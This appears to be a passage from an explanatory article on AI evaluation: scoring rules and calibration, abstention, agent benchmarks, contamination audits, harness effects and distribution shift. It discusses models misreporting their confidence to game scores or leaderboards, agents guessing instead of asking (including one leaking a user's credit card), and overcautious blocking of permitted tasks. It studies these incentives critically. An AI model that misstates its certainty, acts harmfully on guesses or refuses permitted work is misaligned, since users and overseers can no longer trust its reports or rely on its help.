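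Tripathi chose this rule partly so that wrong answers with low confidence couldn't score well. But if an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected score is pc, which is highest at c = 1 whatever p is. A model with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 points on average if it states 70% confidence and 0.70 if it states 100%. If it always states 100%, abstaining scores better only when p is below 0.25. Every question that counts towards the main results has a true-or-false answer, so the likelier answer always has a probability of at least 50%, and the best strategy is to answer everything with 100% confidence.

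The 0.25 points for abstaining would make sense if models were honest. An honest model expects p² points, which equals 0.25 when p is 50%. Subtracting c²/2 from the score of every answered question, right or wrong, would make honesty the best policy, because the result is half the RLCR reward. (An abstention should then earn 0.125 to keep the threshold at 50%.)

The benchmark's overall score includes a partial safeguard, a component that measures whether more confident answers are more often right. A model that states 100% confidence every time gains nothing from this component. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar accuracy but scored very differently on it.

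### Six marking schemes borrowed from exams

Teachers have tried many ways to score tests other than counting right answers. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), by researchers at the University of Maryland, New York University and Nanyang Technological University, used six of them to score 31 models on multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. In the table, n is the number of answer options.

| Scheme | Points | Best strategy |
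|---|---|---|
| Negative marking | 1 if right, −1/(n − 1) if wrong, 0 for abstaining | Always give the likeliest answer |
| Confidence-based marking | Low confidence: 1 or 0. Medium: 2 or −2. High: 3 or −6 | Medium above 67%, high above 80% |
| Point allocation | Brier score over all the options | State the true probability of each option |
| Elimination | Share of wrong options ruled out, or 0 if the right one goes | Depends on the probabilities of all the options |
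| Elimination with penalties | 1/(n − 1) for each wrong option ruled out, −1 for the right one | Rule out options with a probability below 1/n |
| Answer until correct | 1 for the first try, falling in equal steps to 0 for the last | Try the options in order of probability |

A test's scoring rule determines the best strategy for answering it. Negative marking, for instance, only cancels the expected gain from a blind guess, so abstaining never has a higher expected score than a best guess. Confidence-based marking avoids the problem with equal stakes because the penalty for a wrong answer rises faster with confidence than the reward for a right one. But a wrong answer at low confidence loses no points, so this scheme doesn't reward abstaining either.

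Negative marking and confidence-based marking ranked the models much as accuracy did. The other four scoring methods changed the ranking more than rewording the accuracy prompt did. One likely reason is that these four use a model's judgment of several options, whereas the first two depend mainly on its top choice.

Under these schemes, GPT models rarely abstained and stated high confidence, while Command-R+, an older Cohere model, abstained often. This isn't evidence that Command-R+ judged its own limits better, because negative marking gives models no reason to abstain.

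The researchers compared each scheme's ranking with LLM Arena, where people vote on models' replies, to see which scheme best predicts what users like. The answer-until-correct scheme often matched best, with a larger advantage over accuracy for mathematics and expert questions than for creative writing. It rewards a model for changing its answer when told it is wrong. Models don't state their confidence and can't abstain, so a wildly overconfident model could still come first. The result gives developers a commercial reason to look beyond accuracy, but not to improve calibration. It is also only a correlation between rankings, and *Check The Scoreboard* notes that LLM Arena doesn't disclose its prompts or settings.

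### Penalties for retrieval systems

Many companies connect a model to their own documents, which it searches before answering. Such a system should decline when the documents don't contain the answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial systems on 1,000 short factual questions, three times each. Wrong answers carried a penalty of 4, so answering was better than declining only when the answer was more than 80% likely to be correct. The systems weren't told about the penalty, so the scores reflect how the products normally behave.

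The documents lacked the answers to 18 of the questions. Any answer to one of these also lost 4 points, even if it was right.

| System | Accuracy | Abstained | Right when it answered | Score with penalty | Answered when the documents lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 0.793 | 98.1% |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 0.862 | 22.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 0.767 | 16.7% |

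OpenAI overtakes Gemini, which is first on accuracy, when the penalty is applied. Without the special rule for missing answers, OpenAI would still lead at a penalty of 4 (0.872 against 0.848), but Gemini would lead at a penalty of 1 (0.938 against 0.929). OpenAI's lead over Gemini also narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, so the change in first place is uncertain.

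The difference in behaviour is much clearer. Gemini gave an answer in 53 of 54 attempts at questions whose answers were missing from the source, and 33 of those answers were right, presumably because of its training. Penalising those 33 makes sense for a company that wants every reply to come from its documents. But the penalty tests whether a model keeps to its source rather than whether it is calibrated, since a model could be 99% sure of a correct answer and still lose 4 points.

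CustomGPT.ai employs Do Rosario and colleagues, who tested its product alongside those of two other companies. They had three language models grade the answers with the source of each answer hidden, and CustomGPT.ai's product came last on the main score. They also disclose that only the other two systems received an explicit instruction to decline, which makes the abstention rates hard to compare.

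### Agents that stop to ask

AI agents take actions, such as editing a database or sending a payment, so a wrong guess can do damage that a wrong sentence wouldn't. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that benchmarks reward agents for acting even when they are unsure. In AgentBench's database tasks, the grader compares the final table with the correct one, so an agent that correctly guesses a record number gets the same credit as one that checks. WebArena limits the number of steps, so checking can use up the steps an agent needs to finish. GAIA scores only the final answer. The paper also cites Kapoor and colleagues' finding that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card number.

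Asking is better than plain abstention because the agent can finish the task once it has a reply. Suppose a user says "give Sarah a bonus" and two employees are called Sarah. Guessing has a 50% chance of success. If completing the task earns 1 point, the wrong action costs L and the delay from asking costs k, then asking pays when

k < (1 − p)(1 + L)

With no penalty for errors, asking about Sarah scores better than guessing if it loses the agent less than half a point. But when a benchmark has nobody to reply, or treats a pause as failure, asking loses the whole point, so guessing always scores better. With a penalty of L = 9, even an agent that is 90% sure should ask if doing so loses it less than a full point.

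Newer tests punish some harmful actions, but often only by removing credit. In its version of AutomationBench, which tests office tasks across several apps, Artificial Analysis gives zero to any task in which the agent breaks a safety rule. An agent that has safely completed half of a task's objectives loses that credit if it then breaks a rule, but an agent that has completed none scores zero whether it breaks a rule or stops. Only a negative score would make a harmful action worse than doing nothing. Artificial Analysis's legal benchmark similarly gives zero to any piece of work with a serious hallucination.

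Too much caution can also make a system less useful. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested software that blocks an agent's next action when information or permission is missing. In 144 scenarios across seven model families, it stopped 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, while usability on permitted tasks was 75% to 92%.

### Do developers and users want cautious models?

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reported wrong answers and abstentions separately. Independent tests now allow such comparisons even if a developer doesn't publish its own figures. Artificial Analysis had results for 86 models when version 1.1 launched. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, hallucination rates were one of the few subcategories of an earlier Intelligence Index that clearly separated the leading models.

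Newer models do not all hallucinate less. The Decoder reports that Meta nearly halved Muse Spark 1.1's hallucination rate because the model declines to answer more often. Grok 4.5 knows more than its predecessor but hallucinates significantly more.

The commercial objection is that users dislike being refused. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that common product metrics, such as the share of tasks completed and the number of turns taken, penalise an agent for every question it asks, even a necessary one. Their argument is about what these metrics reward, and it doesn't show that cautious products lose customers. The LLM Arena comparison doesn't show this either, because it tested whole rankings rather than users' reactions to abstentions.

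The strength of the objection depends on the stakes. If abstaining carries a penalty of k points for wasting the user's time, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (L − k)/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for an error. With k = 0.2, this lowers the threshold from 50% to 40% when L is 1, but only from 90% to 88% when L is 9. A trivia app therefore has some reason to let its model guess more than AA-Omniscience would reward, while a medical service has almost none.

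A system can also decline questions it lacks the information to answer without declining many others. In the retrieval test, CustomGPT.ai's system declined about 10% of the questions whose answers were in its documents. OpenAI's declined about 2% of those questions, and still declined 78% of the attempts at questions whose answers were missing. Reporting both rates would show a buyer whether a system declines mainly when the answer is missing or declines often regardless.

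### When only first place counts

Even a proper score can encourage exaggeration if the benefit comes from ranking first. Reporting confidence honestly gives the best average score, but a company that wants to advertise the top model cares about its chance of beating everyone else. Jens Witkowski and colleagues studied this problem in forecasting competitions, where a prize for the best score gives forecasters a reason to misreport what they believe.

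Suppose 21 models give the same answers to ten questions, each with a 70% chance of being right, and a leaderboard ranks them by Brier score. If all state 70% confidence, they tie for first place. If one model states 75% instead, its expected Brier score gets slightly worse, from 0.21 to 0.2125. But it ranks first whenever at least eight answers are right, which happens 38% of the time, and last otherwise. If it had stated 70%, a random tie-break would have put it first less than 5% of the time.

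Luck matters less on longer tests. The same exaggeration would succeed about one time in five on a test with 200 questions, the number of cases in RadLE 2.0, and about one time in 700 on a test with 3,000, the number in AA-Omniscience. Smaller exaggerations could still succeed on a long test if the leading models had nearly equal scores. Developers can also enter several versions of a model and advertise whichever does best, which rewards luck even if none of them exaggerates.

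A leaderboard can weaken this incentive by publishing margins of error and treating models within those margins as tied. For example, in a comparison of retrieval systems, Do Rosario and colleagues report confidence intervals that overlap: 0.816 to 0.903 for OpenAI and 0.730 to 0.853 for Gemini.

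## Testing performance outside the training distribution

A margin of error shows how much a score might change with a different sample of questions from the same source. It doesn't show how the model would do on data from another source, such as X-rays from a different hospital. To find that out, researchers have to test the model on data that differs from its training data in some known way. They have done this for years with image classifiers, because they usually know which images the models trained on, but it is much harder with language models.

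### Kinds of shift

Let x be an input, such as a chest X-ray, and y the right answer, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. The relation between x and y can change in several ways.

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs (covariate shift) | Which inputs occur, but not the right answer for each | A new scanner produces grainier X-rays |
| New label frequencies (label shift) | How common each answer is, but not what its cases look like | A hospital starts screening healthy people |
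| Changed relation (concept shift) | The right answer to the same input | Doctors adopt a new definition of the disease |
| Hostile inputs (adversarial shift) | Someone chooses inputs to make the model fail | A fraudster alters a scan until the model misreads it |

The same shift can leave one measure of a model's performance unchanged and sharply lower another. Suppose a model detects 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients, so its accuracy is 90% however common pneumonia is. If half of the patients have pneumonia, 90% of its positive results are right. If only 5% have it, 1,000 patients yield 45 correct positives and 95 false alarms, so only 32% of the positive results are right.

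Consistency is a fault when the correct answer has changed, for example if a model keeps repeating last year's benefit rate. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports on ten weeks in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. Some models presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure.

Hostile inputs need a different kind of test from random ones. If one rewording in 1,000 makes a model fail, its accuracy on a test with random rewordings will be about 99.9%. But an attacker who can try 1,000 rewordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works.

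Calling a model "robust" is informative only if we specify the distribution shift it is robust to. Zhao (2026) makes a similar argument in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, drawing on traditional software engineering, where engineers assess reliability for specified users and conditions of use.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

For years, researchers chose between image classifiers by their scores on the same two test sets, from ImageNet (labelled photographs) and CIFAR-10 (very small images in ten categories). Some of the apparent progress might therefore have come from fitting those particular images.

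*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) tested a broad range of models on a new test set made as close to the original CIFAR-10 test set as possible. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10%. Their larger study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), built new test sets by repeating the processes used to create CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

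We can infer the cause of the drop by comparing models, but not from its size alone. If developers had been fitting the old test images, the newest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test went with 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the models ranked in almost the same order on the old and new tests. The team concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that even this small change lowered the models' accuracy.

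Later work explained much of the ImageNet drop. The team that built the new test set had tried to match its difficulty to the original's by using how often human annotators agreed that an image showed its label. Each image had only a few annotators, so some ambiguous images got high agreement by chance and entered the new set. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) corrected for this and found that only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points it studied remained unexplained. Researchers can accidentally introduce a distribution shift even when they follow the original procedure for building a dataset.

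### Synthetic corruptions

A more controlled approach is to damage existing test images by a known amount. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C for this purpose. It covers common corruptions, such as noise, rather than damage an attacker designs to do the most harm. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), describes 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered versions of the test.

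The mean corruption error compares a model's error rates on corrupted images with those of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. For each of 15 types of corruption, it divides the sum of the model's error rates over five levels by AlexNet's sum, then averages the 15 results. This figure improves whenever a model gets better at recognising images in general, so a relative version first subtracts each model's error rate on clean images from its error rates on corrupted ones.

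Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 45% of clean images and 80% of corrupted ones, while a newer model misclassifies 25% and 60%. The newer model's corruption error is 60/80 = 0.75, which is better than AlexNet's 1. But its relative corruption error is (60 − 25)/(80 − 45) = 1, the same as AlexNet's, because corruption adds 35 points to both models' error rates. Hendrycks and Dietterich found roughly this pattern in real models. Relative robustness to corruption hardly changed between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNet models.

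### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs or video frames. It seldom did, and most training methods meant to improve robustness gave little or no benefit on natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied datasets sometimes helped, but most of the gap in accuracy between the original and shifted images remained.

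To compare models' robustness fairly, researchers separated it from general accuracy. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on the original data and fitted a curve to the models trained in the standard way. The curve gives the accuracy to expect after the shift, and a model's effective robustness is its distance above the curve.

The curve matters because the drop in accuracy shrinks as models approach 100%, even if a shift halves the odds of a right answer for every standard model.

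| Accuracy on old data | Odds on old data | Odds on new data | Accuracy on new data | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 13.3 points |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 81.8% | 8.2 points |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 9.5 to 1 | 90.5% | 4.5 points |

All three models have an effective robustness of zero, although the drop for the best is a third of the drop for the worst.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that models' accuracy after a shift in the data rises almost in a straight line with their ordinary accuracy, once both are rescaled to allow for the ceiling at 100%. This held for ImageNet, CIFAR-10, satellite images and wildlife photographs, and across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. Where such a line holds, ranking models by ordinary accuracy also ranks them by accuracy after the shift, and a separate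 robustness test adds information only about models that depart from the line.

### Exceptions to the line

Some models lie far above the line. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web instead of on ImageNet's labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared CLIP with a standard ResNet that had the same accuracy on ImageNet.

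| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |

When they adapted CLIP to ImageNet, its ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but its average accuracy on the shifted datasets fell slightly.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) traced CLIP's advantage mainly to its varied training data. This helps explain the result, but it also means that a test that is a distribution shift for one model may not be for another. Sketches are clearly outside the training distribution of a model trained only on ImageNet photographs, but a model trained on 400 million images from the web has probably seen many sketches.

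Miller and colleagues found a weaker relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance for some synthetic corruptions and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which the relation can reverse (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*).

The model that is most accurate on familiar data can be less accurate elsewhere if it has learned a shortcut. Suppose that in the training hospitals, the colour of the tissue stain happens to correlate with the diagnosis. A model that relies on colour might get 95% right there and 60% right elsewhere, while a model that relies on the shape of the cells gets 90% and 85%. A developer who chose by accuracy on familiar data would pick the model that does worse at other hospitals.

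### What nobody outside can know about language models

All these studies depend on knowing the training data. The large developers don't publish theirs, so an outside tester can't tell which questions differ from the data a model was trained on.

Using recent material only partly solves this, because a new question can still be similar to what a model has seen. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a video game released after the model's training data ends. The model can't have read about the game's release version, but the game is a sequel, and people had written about the original for years.

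The opposite problem is contamination, in which test questions or their answers end up in the training data. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 100 of a benchmark's 500 questions and can solve 60% of the rest. It scores 340 out of 500, or 68%, but only 60% on a fresh set of equally hard questions. Memorisation inflated the first score, so the 8-point drop can be mistaken for poor robustness. The model does as well on new questions as an uncontaminated model that scores 60% on both sets.

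### Rewritten questions

One way to look for contamination is to write new questions that match the old ones. Researchers at Scale did this for GSM8K, the benchmark of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). Human writers produced about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty and length, called GSM1k. In the final version of the paper, accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points from GSM8K to GSM1k. Several families of models did consistently worse on the new problems, but the frontier models of the time showed little sign of this. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause.

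In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored lower on average on the new versions than on the originals, and their scores varied across the 50 sets. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 percentage points for one small Google model and about 15 for one from Microsoft.

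That variation is weaker evidence of fragility than it looks. If a model had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst of 50 such sets would then average about 18 points by chance alone. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) reanalysed the results and found that, for most individual models, chance could account for the decline in average score.

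Apple's researchers also found a drop in performance that chance can't explain. When they added a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, performance fell by up to 65%. In one problem, somebody picks kiwis over three days, and the added remark is that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. The evidence that the models of 2024 were fragile is much stronger for distracting sentences than for new numbers.

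### The SWE-bench Verified audit

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bugs from 12 public Python projects. A model must write a patch without seeing the tests that will check it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported two problems with the benchmark, which the company had helped create.

The first problem was with the tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, such as using a function name that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked for features that the instructions left out.

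Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. (The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, since OpenAI deliberately audited the ones that models found hard.)

The second problem was contamination. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the instructions didn't name, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning which software release had introduced the parameter. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the instructions for certain tasks. In one case, Gemini did so from little more than the task's identification number.

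GPT-5 had access to the official solutions while it asked the questions, so it could have leaked them. A separate model checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the published examples. The evidence that all three models had been exposed to some of the tasks is convincing. OpenAI also claims that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, but it doesn't estimate how many points the exposure added. Contamination probably matters most on the flawed tasks, because a model that has memorized the original patch can supply a name that even a skilled model couldn't work out.

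The research organisation Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the benchmark. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where its probes had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

Another approach is to design tasks unlike any that a model is likely to have seen. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. The score measures how efficiently a model plays compared with people, not just how many games it finishes.

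In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for the same model on the same games. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what the model can see at each step. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off.

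| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with maximum reasoning and no adapter. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

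OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company argues that these settings match how people use its models. ARC Prize believes a generally intelligent system should be able to manage with a minimal interface, and says a shared interface allows a consistent comparison between companies' models. It will publish both scores.

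Both positions make sense if the two harnesses test different shifts. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness changes both the games and the way the model remembers, while the Provider Adapter mostly changes only the games. The higher score is more useful to a company that plans to run Astra through OpenAI's own software, while a company that plans to connect it to a basic interface should expect performance closer to the lower score.

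Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which is still a very large improvement.

The games may not have been entirely new to Astra. ARC Prize doesn't publish the games used for scoring, but 25 others are public, and a developer could build thousands more in the same style. Without knowing the training data, outsiders can't tell whether the scores reflect a general ability to learn new rules or practice with this type of game. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and a narrow format, and it doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent.

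### Succeeding every time on easy questions

A model can also fail on a question it has just answered correctly. Researchers measure this with pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is right, and pass^4, the chance that all four are.

Suppose two models each have 97% accuracy. The first has a 3% chance of failing on any attempt at any question, while the second always fails on the same 3% of questions. The first has a pass@4 (the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds) of almost 100% and a pass^4 (the chance that all four succeed) of 88.5%. The second scores 97% on both. Only the second model's users can learn which questions to avoid.

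*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google DeepMind benchmark has 544 prompts in families of four close variants. To get full credit for a family, a model has to succeed consistently across the variants and across repeated attempts.

Of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and succeeded at least once in every family. But they succeeded consistently in only 85.8% of families on average, and the highest rate was 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less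 on these questions than on text.

Agents show the same gap. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that, across models released over 24 months, accuracy on agent tasks rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly overall and barely at all on open-ended tasks.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if the failure would look absurd. That is a good way to find faults but not to estimate how common they are, so the result on easy questions doesn't mean that leading models fail on one everyday question in 13. Zhao likewise says that a test that represents ordinary use may uncover fewer new faults but gives better evidence of how reliable a system will be for its users.

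Not all of these failures show a lack of robustness. If a model succeeds with one picture of mugs and fails with a slightly different one, the change in input caused or revealed the failure. If it fails on a second attempt at the same picture, the cause is randomness in how the model generates its answer. A single figure for consistent success combines both kinds of failure.

### Why public tests decay and what replacements cost

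A robustness test works only while the shift it tests remains outside the training data. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on any of their 75 image corruptions. Suppose a model gets 80% of clean images right and 60% of noisy ones. After training on the same kind of noise, it gets 78% of the noisy images right, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 2. But if it still gets only 60% of foggy images right, as it did before, it hasn't become more robust to corruptions it wasn't trained on.

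In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) found that networks trained on one kind of image distortion became better than people at handling it, but often failed on another, even when both were types of noise that looked alike to people.

Repeated use of a test does less damage than training on it. Researchers had been choosing models by their ImageNet and CIFAR-10 scores for years, and the models still ranked in almost the same order on the rebuilt test sets. But those researchers kept the test images out of their training data. Language model developers collect text from much of the public web, so a published test question can enter the training data by accident.

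Keeping the questions private is the obvious defence. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports top scores only on unpublished tasks, to reduce overfitting and contamination. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of their prompts. Humanity's Last Exam also has a private set for checking whether models have overfitted to the public questions, but Scale Labs said on an early version of its leaderboard page that it wasn't reporting results from that set.

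Keeping a benchmark private makes its mistakes harder to find, however. Anyone can inspect SWE-bench's public tasks, yet OpenAI still needed several rounds of expert review to discover how many were faulty. If 30% of the tasks in a private benchmark were broken, outsiders would see only that scores had stopped improving.

Private tests are also expensive to build. To check the games in ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and paid $115 for each 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game completed. One session per person would cost $57,500 before bonuses, excluding the cost of designing the games. Google DeepMind launched its benchmark with a three-week contest offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still get wrong, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

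A replacement test also has to be large. If a model gets about 85% of questions right, the difference between its scores on 100 old questions and 100 new ones has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing that to 3 points takes roughly 1,100 questions in each set.

Finally, new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, as happened with the rebuilt ImageNet set. A contest that pays for questions current models fail will produce harder ones, so a lower score on the next edition wouldn't show that models had got worse. Researchers can correct for this by running older models on the new questions, as the ImageNet team did, but only while those models are available, and companies regularly withdraw them.

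## Whether calibration survives a change of data

Calibration compares a model's confidence with its success rate on a particular set of questions, so a model can be calibrated on one set but not on another. If a model states 80% confidence in every answer and gets 80% of common questions right but only 50% of rare ones, it is calibrated on the common questions and overconfident by 30 percentage points on the rare ones.

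Measured calibration also depends on the mix of questions. If nine in ten questions are common, the model is right 77% of the time and looks overconfident by only 3 points. If half are rare, it is right 65% of the time and the gap is 15 points, even though it answers each question as before. Lowering every confidence figure to 65% would close the gap in the second case but make the model underconfident in the first.

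A model that was right on 80% of common questions and 50% of rare ones, and stated those confidences, would be calibrated on any mix of the two. More generally, covariate shift (new inputs, but the same right answer for each) can't make a model miscalibrated if its confidence equals its chance of being right on every kind of question. An ordinary calibration test doesn't check each kind of question separately, because it averages over all answers with the same stated confidence.

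### Image classifiers under growing shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured how calibration changes as data move further from the training set. They trained image classifiers on clean pictures, then tested them on ones with 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths. They also trained a model to predict clicks on adverts and replaced a growing share of its input categories with random ones.

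The table compares an ordinary network with two remedies: temperature scaling fitted on unshifted data, and an ensemble that averages the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting points. The upper quartile is the calibration error that a quarter of the shifted test sets exceeded.

| Shifted data | Calibration error | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
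| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Advert clicks | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| | Upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling helped on images but left large calibration errors under heavy corruption, and on the advert data it was worse than no correction. It applies one fixed adjustment, and the adjustment that suits clean images is too small for corrupted ones, which the network gets wrong more often. Ensembles did best on images, probably because separately trained networks tend to disagree about unusual inputs, which lowers their average confidence. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

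Even ensembles were overconfident in a test on bacterial DNA. The models had been trained to recognize ten classes of bacteria, but the test also included sequences from 60 others, for which any answer was bound to be wrong. Among predictions made with at least 90% confidence, the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on familiar data doesn't usually bring better calibration under shift. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared network designs instead of correction methods and reached a more hopeful conclusion. It tested 180 image models from 16 families. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) had found modern networks poorly calibrated. In the 2021 tests, however, two of the newest designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer,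 were among the best calibrated, and their calibration deteriorated more slowly as corruption increased.

Within most model families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images but better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones. The amount of training data didn't explain the differences between families. When one model's pretraining set grew from 1.3 million to 300 million images, its calibration error after temperature scaling stayed at about 0.018.

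Minderer and colleagues also found that the models with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet kept their lead under several natural distribution shifts. This gives developers some reason to choose between designs using results on familiar data. But those results don't show how large the chosen model's calibration error will be on other data, and the errors generally grew with the shift. Within one model family, the number of bins used to estimate calibration error determined whether more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated.

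### Ten language models trained to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, looked at what a language model learns when researchers train it to be calibrated. They used ten open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered without written reasoning. For each question they calculated two quantities from the probabilities a model gave to the options:

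- Accuracy is the probability of the right option.
- Consistency is 1 − H/ln M, where M is the number of options and H is the entropy, −Σ p ln p. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

The two can differ greatly, as these invented cases with four options show:

| Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the other three | Accuracy | Consistency |
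|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |

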